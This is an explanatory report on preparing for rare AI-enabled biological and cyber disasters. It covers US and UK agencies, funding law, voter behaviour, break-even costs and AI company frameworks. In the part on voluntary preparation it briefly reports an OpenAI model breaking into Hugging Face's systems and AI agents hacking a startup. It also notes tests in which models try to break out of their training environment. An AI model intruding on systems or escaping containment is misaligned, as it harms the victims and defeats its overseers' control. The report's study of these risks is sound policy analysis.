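# Preparing for rare, catastrophic biological and cyber incidents enabled by AI

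## What preparedness means and who is responsible for it

Preparedness for catastrophic incidents is what governments, health services and companies do ahead of events that are unlikely in any one year but could kill or disable very large numbers of people. Advances in artificial intelligence have drawn attention to two such events, a deliberate outbreak of disease and a cyberattack that stops many hospitals or other essential services at once. Experts disagree about how much AI adds to either danger. Most of the arrangements for dealing with these events are older than today's AI models. In the United States, many were set up after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed within weeks.

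A rare catastrophic incident is unlikely in any given year but causes a very large loss. Nobody knows the true figures for an AI-enabled attack, but as an illustration, an attack with a one per cent chance of happening each year and a toll of a million lives would cause an average of 10,000 deaths a year. In 99 years out of 100 nobody would die, and an official who cut the preparedness budget in one of those years would seem to have judged well. Over thirty years, however, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 26 per cent if the yearly chance stayed the same.

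American health officials have long planned for bioterrorism as a rare but catastrophic threat. The Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2023) describes a federal reserve of medicines designed mainly for low-probability, high-consequence attacks. Cyber policy uses a lower threshold. According to SecurityWeek, the official definition of a "significant" cyber incident is one likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public health and safety, among other things. One large ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, could meet that definition without being a catastrophe.

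Prevention covers measures meant to stop the event from happening. For example, an AI developer trains its model to refuse help with weapons, and a company that makes DNA to order checks what its customers are asking for. Preparedness means putting in place beforehand whatever will limit the harm if prevention fails. Response puts those measures to use once the event has begun, and recovery restores normal service. These categories overlap. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of biological threats, divides the task into prevention, detection, attribution (working out who did it), readiness and response, and resilience. As its title suggests, preparedness may also help prevent attacks, because an enemy has less reason to attack a country that can absorb the harm.

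### People, supplies, plans and tests

On 11 September 2001, the US government had trained medical teams ready to work, but some of them spent the first hours waiting because nobody had given them clear direction. Supplies from the federal medicine stockpile reached New York within seven hours. *Never Forget, Always Prepare* (2026), an anniversary essay by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the US health agency in charge of federal medical response, describes both events. The government had people and supplies, but its plan for directing them was weaker, and a realistic test might have exposed the weakness earlier.

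The people needed in a biological event include doctors who can recognise an unusual illness, laboratory staff who can identify it, and nurses who can treat infectious patients without falling ill themselves. Volunteers can help too. ASPR counts about 268,000 in the Medical Reserve Corps, a network of local units that train before emergencies. A cyber event requires engineers who can rebuild computer systems and clinicians who can prescribe and keep records on paper, which many younger staff have rarely had to do.

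Supplies for an outbreak are mostly medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs, diagnostic tests and protective devices. A hospital preparing for an outage needs backups of its data that an intruder cannot reach, a second way to make calls, emergency power and printed forms. It also needs to know which services it will keep running when most of its systems are down.

Plans have to name the person who decides. In an outbreak, someone must have the authority to release stockpiled drugs and to say who receives them first. In an outage, someone must be able to disconnect a hospital's network at any hour without waiting for a committee.

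Tests of preparedness range from discussions to rehearsals with real staff and equipment. American agencies and many hospitals take their vocabulary from the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). Yale New Haven Health's *Exercise Types* divides the program's seven kinds of exercise into those based on discussion (seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games) and those based on operations (drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises). In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through a scenario for four to eight hours without moving people or equipment. A drill tests a single task, such as restoring one database. A functional exercise runs in real time and puts managers under pressure, but the organisers usually only simulate the movement of staff and equipment, according to the State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types*. In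 a full-scale exercise, staff may take equipment to the scene and act as they would in a real event, which makes it the most expensive kind and the hardest to run safely.

The differences matter because a plan that seems sound in discussion can still fail in use. In September 2026, an official of the US cyber agency told infrastructure operators, "If you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work," according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*.

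### The organisations that prepare

AI companies, governments and health services have different responsibilities. The companies control the models and mostly work on prevention. Several have published capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say stronger safeguards will apply. They can also prepare in the narrower sense by having staff who can spot misuse, cut off access and alert the authorities. Health services treat the patients, whatever caused the emergency. Governments gather warnings, buy supplies that no commercial market would support, and coordinate everyone else.

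In the United States, the largest health role belongs to ASPR, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Congress gave it $3.69 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, according to its budget request for the following year, *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026). Most of that money goes to two of its centres, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) and the Strategic National Stockpile (SNS). BARDA pays companies to bring countermeasures through the late stages of development, and by January 2026 it had supported 109 products or uses that won regulatory approval or clearance. The SNS keeps an inventory worth $11.9 billion, which ASPR describes as a short-term buffer for when ordinary supplies run short.

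The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), also part of HHS, tracks disease and guides states on how to distribute and use countermeasures. ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026) describes the committee that connects these bodies, the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise. The Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies assess deliberate threats. The National Institutes of Health fund early research, and BARDA takes over for later development. The Food and Drug Administration judges safety and effectiveness, and the SNS stores some finished products. A delay at any of these stages can hold up the rest.

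For cyberattacks, the central body is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. It works with public and private operators across 16 infrastructure sectors, from energy to health care. ASPR's *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026) explains that HHS is the lead agency for cyber risk in the health sector and that ASPR coordinates this role. A hospital under attack may therefore deal with both CISA and HHS.

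The UK Health Security Agency monitors infectious disease and leads the public health response to outbreaks in England. The AI Security Institute, a separate UK government body, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, including biological and cyber ones, but it is not a regulator. In the EU, the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), a department of the European Commission, helps develop, buy and stockpile countermeasures, while member states remain responsible for their own hospitals.

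### An unexplained outbreak

Suppose an emergency doctor in an American city admits three patients on a Monday with the same severe illness, and the usual tests find nothing. She calls the local health department, which has just had a similar call from across town. By Tuesday evening the state laboratory has ruled out the common causes and the state has asked the CDC for help. Nobody yet knows whether the outbreak is natural. If someone caused it, criminal investigators will want to know how. It might take months to establish any part AI played, but doctors can isolate and treat patients without knowing that.

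By Wednesday local hospitals are running short of protective equipment. State officials consult ASPR's regional coordinator and send a request to the HHS operations centre. ASPR may grant all or part of the request, or refuse it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law does not require an emergency declaration first. Delivery times are less certain than they once were because in 2025 ASPR retired the Strategic National Stockpile's ready-packed consignments, which could reach any part of the country within 12 hours of a decision. Consignments of this kind went to New York in 2001. They held supplies for many kinds of emergency, so they suited a state that did not yet know what it needed.

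The decisions that residents notice most, such as closing a school or ordering quarantine, rest largely with state and local officials.

Federal taxpayers have already bought the stockpiled goods. Once the goods arrive, the state or locality must store and distribute them at its own cost, though it can use federal grants to prepare. Hospitals pay for the extra shifts and recover what they can from insurers. If the outbreak spreads, Congress may approve emergency funding much larger than the regular budget. During the COVID-19 pandemic, HHS planned to use $13.9 billion of such funding for the Strategic National Stockpile, whose regular budget for 2020 was $705 million.

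### A simultaneous outage

Suppose forty hospitals in several states lose access to their patient records at the same time. Nurses notice first, when they cannot open medication charts. Each hospital's technicians first look for a fault in their own systems. The pattern becomes clear only when someone compares reports from different hospitals, perhaps a software company that supplies all forty, or an official at CISA or ASPR.

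A hospital IT outage may not be an attack, but to ward staff the first hour could look much the same either way. *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (The National, 2026) reports that a Microsoft failure in November 2026 left hundreds of NHS hospitals and general practices in Britain unable to confirm appointments or see patient information, and that a Toronto hospital network declared an internal emergency over its email. Microsoft blamed an internal technical and network-capacity problem.

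In the hypothetical case, each hospital's executives decide whether to disconnect systems, postpone operations and send ambulances to other hospitals. By afternoon they discover that those hospitals have the same problem. The federal government offers two main kinds of help, which CISA's *Cyber Incident Response* traces to a presidential directive. CISA leads asset response, which means protecting and restoring the victim's systems, and the FBI leads threat response, which means pursuing the attacker. ASPR coordinates the health side. But the national plan for cyber incidents, first published in 2016, is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government, including private hospitals.

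By Wednesday the paper system is under strain. SC Media's *Why ransomware is so dangerous for healthcare* points out that hospitals designed their paper procedures to be used for hours, not weeks.

Each hospital pays for its own repairs and lost income, except what its insurer covers. No federal warehouse holds spare hospital computer systems. ASPR, the health preparedness agency, has $1.8 million in its 2026 budget for cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, compared with $938 million for the stockpile programme. CISA has a separate budget, so total federal cyber spending is higher. Some small hospitals can get outside help through a free cybersecurity assistance programme for rural hospitals, which the government launched in October 2026 (Geller, 2026, *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*).

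The outbreak starts small and leaves some time to act, while the outage starts at full size. Public officials make many of the large decisions in the outbreak, but hospital executives, most of them outside government, are in charge on the first morning of the outage. In Britain, where most hospitals belong to the NHS, the state would pay for both much more directly.

### Money and legal duties

Congress normally passes two separate laws for a preparedness programme in the United States, an authorisation that defines what an agency may do and an appropriation that allows it to spend money. The House has had a rule separating the two since 1837. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that the rules of each chamber require this separation, but the Constitution does not. Congress may fund a programme whose authorisation has lapsed, and does so routinely enough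 that the Congressional Budget Office compiles a list every year.

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) is the 2006 law behind most federal health preparedness. Its core authorities expired in 2023, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), which announced a renewal bill on 24 November 2026. The programmes have stayed open despite the lapse. ASPR lists the authorisations for BARDA and the SNS as "indefinite", and Congress has continued to fund them. Trahan's office argues that the lapse has left agencies, manufacturers and suppliers uncertain about the future, which is plausible for products that take years to develop.

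An agency can also have the authority to act but too little money. Its statutory duties remain in force even if Congress doesn't fund them fully, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization of Appropriations* (2016). The president's budget is only a request. For 2026, the administration requested $2.83 billion for ASPR, and Congress approved about $870 million more.

Governments can impose legal duties on hospitals and companies in several ways. They can pass a law that sets a requirement and a fine for breaking it, such as the American health privacy law that requires hospitals to report breaches of patient data. They can make preparation a condition of a licence to operate, as they do for nuclear power stations, which must maintain emergency plans. They can also attach conditions to the payments they make for services. US hospitals must maintain emergency preparedness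 programmes to take part in Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance schemes for older and poorer people, and few could manage without that income.

The sanction gives such a duty its force. HHS's cybersecurity goals for hospitals carry no sanction, and ASPR describes them as voluntary. Even a statutory duty can lack a sanction in practice. The law requires a yearly review of the SNS's contents, but the Congressional Research Service records that the responsible committee missed the reviews for 2017, 2018 and 2019, and Congress could not threaten it with a fine or the loss of a licence.

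People disagree about who should pay to prepare for AI-enabled incidents, who should be in charge, and whether the law should require preparation. Some want binding requirements for AI companies and essential services, with yearly funding that continues through long periods without an incident. Others favour voluntary preparation led by the AI companies, because the companies know their models best and can change safeguards faster than a legislature can change a law. Advocates of all-hazards planning would spend on staff, supplies and systems that are useful in any emergency, without a separate plan for AI. Still others would put prevention and everyday health care first, since a rare attack may never come and patients need treatment now.

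## The case for legal duties and protected yearly funding

Money for biodefence tends to rise after a scare and then fall. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) calls this a cycle of "panic and neglect", according to Axios' *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup* (2024). People who favour legal duties and protected funding think the cycle is especially dangerous for AI-enabled attacks, because the quiet period could last for decades. They want Congress to set in law what companies and hospitals must keep ready, and to set aside money that does not depend on how worried people are in a given year.

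### Who would have to do what

No federal law requires AI developers to test models for biological risk before release, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In their Harvard study of biological threats, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call for Congress to require developers of the most capable models to run such tests, monitor for misuse after release and report incidents. A federal body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set the testing standards.

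The Harvard team would also make more use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over private industry. The Act lets the government conduct compulsory industry surveys, which the team would use to find out which safeguards AI companies have in place and which they have decided against. It also lets the government require companies to prioritize its contracts over others. The team thinks this power could force a company to adopt a safeguard it has declined, but only if the company already has the means and the government can define exactly what it wants.

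Jeff Coller, a professor of RNA biology at Johns Hopkins University, supports a Senate bill that would require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and the sequences they request. He adds that a single screening failure could be catastrophic, so he also wants a defence ready.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose that any hospital that takes part in Medicare or Medicaid and exceeds a certain size, perhaps 100 beds, be required to keep staff who can run clinical trials. The federal government would help to pay for this trial network through contracts agreed in advance, and hospitals that did not comply would lose their Medicare and Medicaid payments. During the COVID-19 pandemic, treating American hospital patients could have shown which drugs worked, but at the peak fewer than one per cent of them were in randomised trials. In Britain, the large RECOVERY trial of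 COVID-19 treatments took a median of eight days to get approval to enrol patients, compared with 115 days across European countries.

Drug and biotechnology companies would face no such duty. Under the same plan, Congress would create a National Strategic Bio Readiness Reserve that they could choose to join. Each member would sign a contract promising the government a share, for example about 10 per cent, of its laboratories, computing power or production lines in an emergency. In return, it would receive guaranteed government business every year, whether or not an emergency came. The law would set what triggers a call-up and how fast members must respond, and would require yearly audits. Members would also practise with federal teams.

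The model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which American airlines have promised aircraft and crews to the military since 1951. The Pentagon has called on them three times, in 1990, in 2002 and for the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021. The airlines received government contracts worth $2.1 billion in 2023 and $736.5 million in 2024, which paid for flights as well as the promise. The comparison is imperfect because a passenger jet can carry soldiers with little alteration, whereas a factory that makes one drug may need new equipment and regulatory approval before it can make another.

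Coller has a similar aim but takes Operation Warp Speed as his model. In that 2020 programme, the US government bought manufacturing capacity before anyone knew which COVID-19 vaccine would work. Coller wants a permanent version that has a budget on the scale of national defence and keeps factories in working order between emergencies. Each year, the programme would have to produce a countermeasure against a hypothetical virus in a timed exercise and publish the results. Coller co-founded the Alliance for mRNA Medicines, so his field would gain from such a programme, although he says it should support many kinds of technology.

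He expects AI to reduce the time needed to design a countermeasure to hours within a few years, and he thinks the hard part is sustaining the system. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues at Harvard see two further bottlenecks, which are testing whether the product works in patients and delivering it. Operation Warp Speed relied on the Defense Department for much of its contracting and transport, and in another crisis the military might be busy elsewhere. The team would therefore give the health department its own regional distribution hubs, with delivery contracts signed in advance.

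Greg Burel, who once ran the Strategic National Stockpile, proposes fewer new measures. In *It's time to take bioweapons seriously*, Burel (2026) calls on Congress to renew PAHPA, the lapsed 2006 preparedness law, and to give BARDA, ASPR and the stockpile the money they need. AI is only one of his reasons. He also discusses chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and draws on intelligence assessments of countries such as Iran and North Korea.

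Sherwood-Randall and colleagues make the most specific proposals for protecting the money. Their Biological Early Warning Trust Fund would pay for disease monitoring several years at a time, keeping it running between outbreaks, and would match what states spend. A separate research reserve at the National Institutes of Health would release money automatically when a threat met conditions written into law, so that scientists could respond to an outbreak without waiting for Congress to vote. A later Congress could still change the law behind either fund.

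Burel gives no figure for the funding he wants, and neither does the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in its July 2026 paper, which made AI the sixteenth technology priority in the Commission's biodefence plan. The paper lists areas for investment, including AI-assisted disease surveillance, faster development of countermeasures and secure facilities for testing models. Without cost estimates, it is hard to judge whether these investments would be worth the money.

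### Why hospitals and companies do too little on their own

Suppose a hospital keeps ten isolation beds staffed and empty. Insurers pay for treating patients, so in an ordinary year the beds only cost money. If a dangerous infection arrives, the beds help stop it from spreading to people in other cities who have never paid the hospital anything. Economists call this benefit a public good, because nobody can be excluded from it and one person's protection does not reduce another's. A shorter epidemic is a public good, but a dose of vaccine is not, since only one person can have it. Every hospital would benefit if some other hospital kept the beds, so too few hospitals keep them.

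Drug companies face the same problem more acutely. As Coller puts it, there is no market for a pathogen that does not exist yet. The US government has tried to create a market through Project BioShield, which promises to buy countermeasures with few other customers. In *Twenty Years of Project BioShield*, a discussion at the Washington think tank CSIS, one speaker recalled that BARDA's founders had expected large drug companies to welcome the new agency, but the companies had not. He said companies lose enthusiasm if the government does not buy, and that members of Congress think first of cutting the funds when no threat is immediate.

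The public-good argument is weaker for cyberattacks. A hospital that can restore its records quickly protects its own income, so it already has a reason to pay for backups. That incentive is too weak, because neighbouring hospitals have to take the patients when its emergency department closes. The argument therefore justifies public funding for all of an idle vaccine factory but only part of a hospital's computer security.

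Preparing is also difficult because the government pays for it out of this year's budget, while the benefit comes in some unknown later year, quite possibly under another president. If voters notice what a government spends after a disaster but overlook what it spent before, politicians who want to be re-elected will put off spending on preparation.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this using results from about 3,100 counties in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up federal spending on relief and on preparedness separately over the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and help with clearing debris, while preparedness included flood defences and planning for earthquakes. They looked at whether the president's party did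 better in a county when either kind of spending rose there. They compared each county with its own record and took out the national swing, so a county's constant lean towards one party could not by itself produce the result.

Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.77 percentage points to the party's vote share, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Its estimated effect was slightly below zero, and even the top of the 95 per cent margin of error (calculated here from the published standard error) was about a seventh of the effect of relief for the same percentage rise in spending. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

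Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of the neglected spending. A 1 per cent rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with a 0.105 per cent fall in disaster damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the fall was worth $49.4 million, while the extra preparedness cost $6.7 million, a saving of $7.37 per dollar spent. Because flood defences last longer than one cycle, the researchers then added savings from later cycles, assuming 4 per cent annual interest and 6 per cent annual wear, which raised the estimate to about $15.

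The $15 figure has since become a popular argument for preparedness, but it deserves some caution. The margin of error around the $7.37 estimate runs from about $1.60 to $13. The figure is also an average, and the next dollar would probably save less if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects. It comes from floods, storms and similar events, which caused damage in nearly every county in nearly every cycle. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-enabled attacks to make the same estimate. The study supports the case for protected funding through its evidence that voters ignored preparedness even for disasters they saw often.

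Its evidence on why they did so supports the case less well. Voters gave no credit for projects that began and ended within one president's term, though they should have given some if they simply could not wait for the benefits. Relief in the year before the election did not count for much more than earlier relief. The clearest pattern was that voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, and not when it paid for debris removal or other help for whole communities. This fits better with people undervaluing public goods than with their being short-sighted. Almost none of the preparedness money went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would have rewarded it in that form.

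Voters do sometimes care about preparation. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security after September 2001, which passengers could see. In late 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents ranked repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, so the true fall was probably smaller. The practical lesson for advocates of legislation is to pass a law while people still remember the disaster.

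### How likely does an attack have to be?

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2022), by the economists Rachel Glennerster, Christopher Snyder and Brandon Joel Tan, provides an estimate closer to the case of biological attack. It evaluates a programme to build vaccine factories and secure their supplies before the next pandemic, giving the world enough capacity to vaccinate 70 per cent of its people within six months. The programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards, with an expected net gain of more than $400 billion. The economists based the likelihood of pandemics on the historical record of epidemics, so the estimate reflects the risk of natural disease. It also depends on scientists finding a vaccine that the factories can make.

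There is no such record for attacks that use AI, but an illustrative calculation can show what assumptions would justify spending on preparedness. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is one per cent and the loss would be $10 trillion, counting both deaths and economic damage. The expected loss is then $100 billion a year. A preparedness programme that cut the loss by a tenth would save an average of $10 billion a year. If the programme cost $5 billion a year, its benefits would be twice its cost.

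The programme breaks even when its yearly cost equals the yearly chance of an attack multiplied by the loss it would prevent. Preventing a tenth of a $10 trillion loss would save $1 trillion. At a cost of $5 billion a year, the programme therefore pays for itself if the yearly chance of an attack is above 0.5 per cent, or one attack in 200 years. The table shows how this threshold changes with the size of the loss and the share prevented.

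| Loss from an attack | Share of the loss prevented | Break-even yearly chance for a $5 billion programme |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 50% | 0.1% (once in 1,000 years) |
| $10 trillion | 10% | 0.5% (once in 200 years) |
| $10 trillion | 2% | 2.5% (once in 40 years) |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 5% (once in 20 years) |

The calculation leaves out any use of the programme in natural epidemics. If the programme saved an average of $2 billion a year in those, its expected benefit in an attack would have to cover only the remaining $3 billion, and the break-even chance in the main example would fall to 0.3 per cent.

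Critics are right that nobody knows the probability, but a government can use the break-even test without an exact figure. It only needs to judge whether the yearly chance is likely to be above or below the break-even level. Suppose a minister thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 3 per cent. The average is 1.55 per cent, about three times the break-even level in the main example, so the programme is worth funding despite the minister's uncertainty. Refusing to spend also implies a judgement that the probability is below the break-even level.

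### When the law fixes on the wrong threat

The same critics also object that a law may tie the money to the wrong danger, because a rule that stops politicians from raiding the fund can also stop officials from redirecting it. This has happened with Project BioShield, which spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year but by law can spend it only on threats that the Department of Homeland Security has formally listed. rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* describes the list as narrow and outdated, and the department as slow to add to it.

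Screening of DNA orders has had a similar problem. For more than two decades, companies have compared orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins. In late 2025, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, researchers showed that most commercial screening programs missed versions of dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. A law requiring companies to check orders against a fixed list would have made them keep using a method that no longer worked well enough.

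Break-even analysis does not answer this objection, because the unknown is now the share of the loss that the programme prevents. If the $5 billion programme prevents a tenth of the loss from some agents and none from the rest, and an attacker has a one-in-five chance of choosing an agent it covers, it prevents 2 per cent of the loss on average. The break-even chance then rises from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent, and a programme that looked cheap may not be worth its cost.

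Advocates can answer this objection by choosing carefully what the law specifies. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would reserve laboratories and production lines, which can be used against more than one disease, and would have DNA companies screen both what a sequence does and who is ordering it. They would leave the standards for AI tests to a federal agency, which can revise them without a new act of Congress. Coller's yearly trial against a hypothetical virus would also help, because a poor result would show officials that the programme no longer matched the threat. The hospital duty is safer still, because trial staff would be useful in any epidemic and could study ordinary treatments between epidemics.

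These answers work well for flexible capacity but less well for a stock of finished drugs. The objection therefore applies most strongly to Burel's request to fund the existing programmes, unless Congress also changes what those programmes may buy. Someone also still has to update a flexible law. The government missed reviews of the Strategic National Stockpile, so a new law would need deadlines and consequences for the government as well as for the companies and hospitals it regulates.

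## The case for voluntary preparation led by the AI companies

A flexible law still depends on an official to update it. People who favour voluntary preparation would leave the updating to the AI companies, because they learn of a new danger first. A developer tests a model before anyone outside can use it, so it may know well before any government that the model has become good at finding flaws in software. Its staff can also close an account, withdraw a feature or stop a training run on the day they decide to.

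Governments rarely move as fast as AI does. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, worries most about how fast the technology is moving compared with the institutions that have to respond to it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The core authorities of PAHPA, the main American preparedness law, lapsed in 2023, and Congress has not renewed them.

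OpenAI showed how quickly a company can act in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks. It paused any Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and introduced closer monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. By then, another OpenAI model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, although OpenAI said the breach was not its only reason for acting.

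OpenAI's written rules have changed more slowly. The company published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and its second in April 2025, and was rewriting the second in August 2026. A legislature could also revise its rules in sixteen months, so the AI companies' advantage in speed is mainly in their staff's day-to-day decisions.

AI companies see their models before anyone else does, but they may not discover everything the models can do. The Star notes that outside researchers regularly find dangerous gaps in the safety controls of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

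### Who holds this view

The Trump administration has mostly favoured cooperating with AI companies over compelling them. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order on advanced AI that calls on agencies to work "collaboratively with the private sector" (quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). The order asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models a month before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land (2026) cites an adviser who says Trump delayed signing the stricter version after industry pushback, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. Politico published the draft on 22 May and Trump signed the final order on 2 June, so a president can also change a rule within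 days, in this case leaving the government less time to examine each model.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. But the companies do not argue for voluntary action alone. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, responded to the order by saying that safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions. In September, OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that no company alone can sufficiently mitigate dangers such as new biological threats.

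A company can without contradiction want to choose its own safeguards and also want a legal minimum for its competitors, because a careful developer loses customers if a careless one can release the same product sooner.

### How a company framework works

A company framework links what a model can do to what the developer must do before releasing it. METR, which evaluates AI models, first proposed such policies, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations. OpenAI also has an older, voluntary framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. Its second version (2025) focuses on harm that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to speed up AI research.

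The process starts with automated tests. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker might find a way around the refusals. It treats the score as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find ways to get better results from it. If the result is unclear, the company can study the model more closely, for example by asking biologists to try it or by running a laboratory experiment.

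The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Each danger has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a model at the Critical level could open new ones.

| | High | Critical |
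|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cyber | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
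| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model during development and have safeguards against misuse before release | Have safeguards during development too, and halt further development until it has specified them |

Once a model reaches the High level, staff write a second report. They list the ways someone could use the model to cause severe harm, match each to a safeguard, and give evidence that the safeguard works. They can argue that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitoring will catch a dangerous user in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. A model that refuses less often can therefore still pass if the company restricts who uses it.

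The Safety Advisory Group then recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides and can do so without the group's involvement. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but nobody outside the company has a veto.

Astra exposed a gap in these rules. In version 2, OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, and that it would halt development of such a model until it had specified the safeguards. When a Critical model became a possibility in August 2026, OpenAI had not finished the update. It paused only the work that did not meet its new security requirements, although at that point it had not classified the model as Critical.

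OpenAI has since added further checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. Staff now also write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and tests the training environment by having other models try to break out of it.

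Anthropic's counterpart is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. Version 3.0 relies on roadmaps for future safety work and reports on the risks of Anthropic's models (Anthropic, 2026).

### If prevention fails

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is almost entirely about preventing incidents rather than preparing for them. For a model at the Critical biological level, OpenAI says it would contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness, but it commits no money or staff and sets no date. In the same version, it gave safety drills a lower priority because it was moving to continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards to find weaknesses. Unlike red-teaming, which can show whether a filter blocks a dangerous request, a drill would show whether the employee on duty at night knows whom to call after the filter has failed.

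OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes the company's plans for responding to an incident in more detail. The company keeps one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents. A warning may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether the event counts as an incident, rate its severity and alert the right teams. Investigators then look for the cause and contain the damage, and the company checks whether the law requires it to tell the authorities.

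These preparations are useful, particularly for finding and stopping a user who is planning an attack. If investigators suspected that someone had used an OpenAI model to cause an outbreak, the company could search its records and close the account. Doctors would quickly need other information from the company, such as which disease the user had asked about. Neither document names a health agency that OpenAI's staff should contact or describes an exercise with hospitals, though Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework lists better channels to law enforcement as a possible safeguard.

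OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law. It applies to risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's voluntary framework. OpenAI may well have had response plans before any law required them, but its fullest public account of them is in this legally required document.

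### What companies give to defenders

AI companies can also prepare the people who would face an attack. A model that finds software flaws is useful both to criminals and to the engineers who have to fix them. If the engineers get it first, they may fix the flaws before criminals can look for them. Anthropic has used this approach with Mythos, which it limited to a small group of trusted partners such as banks and large technology companies. It added another 150 organisations in June 2026, according to Fortune. OpenAI has loosened the restrictions on a cyber model, GPT-5.6-cyber, for trusted security researchers, according to a headline in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

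Hospitals can benefit from these programmes without taking part, because they run software that large technology companies make and repair. But hospitals still have to install the repairs, which may take weeks at a small hospital with one technician. By then, attackers may have similar tools.

In biology, defenders mainly want to detect outbreaks sooner and develop treatments faster. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs have launched a "bioresilience" programme with more than 15 partnerships involving governments, scientists and biosecurity groups, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. OpenAI offers access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme.

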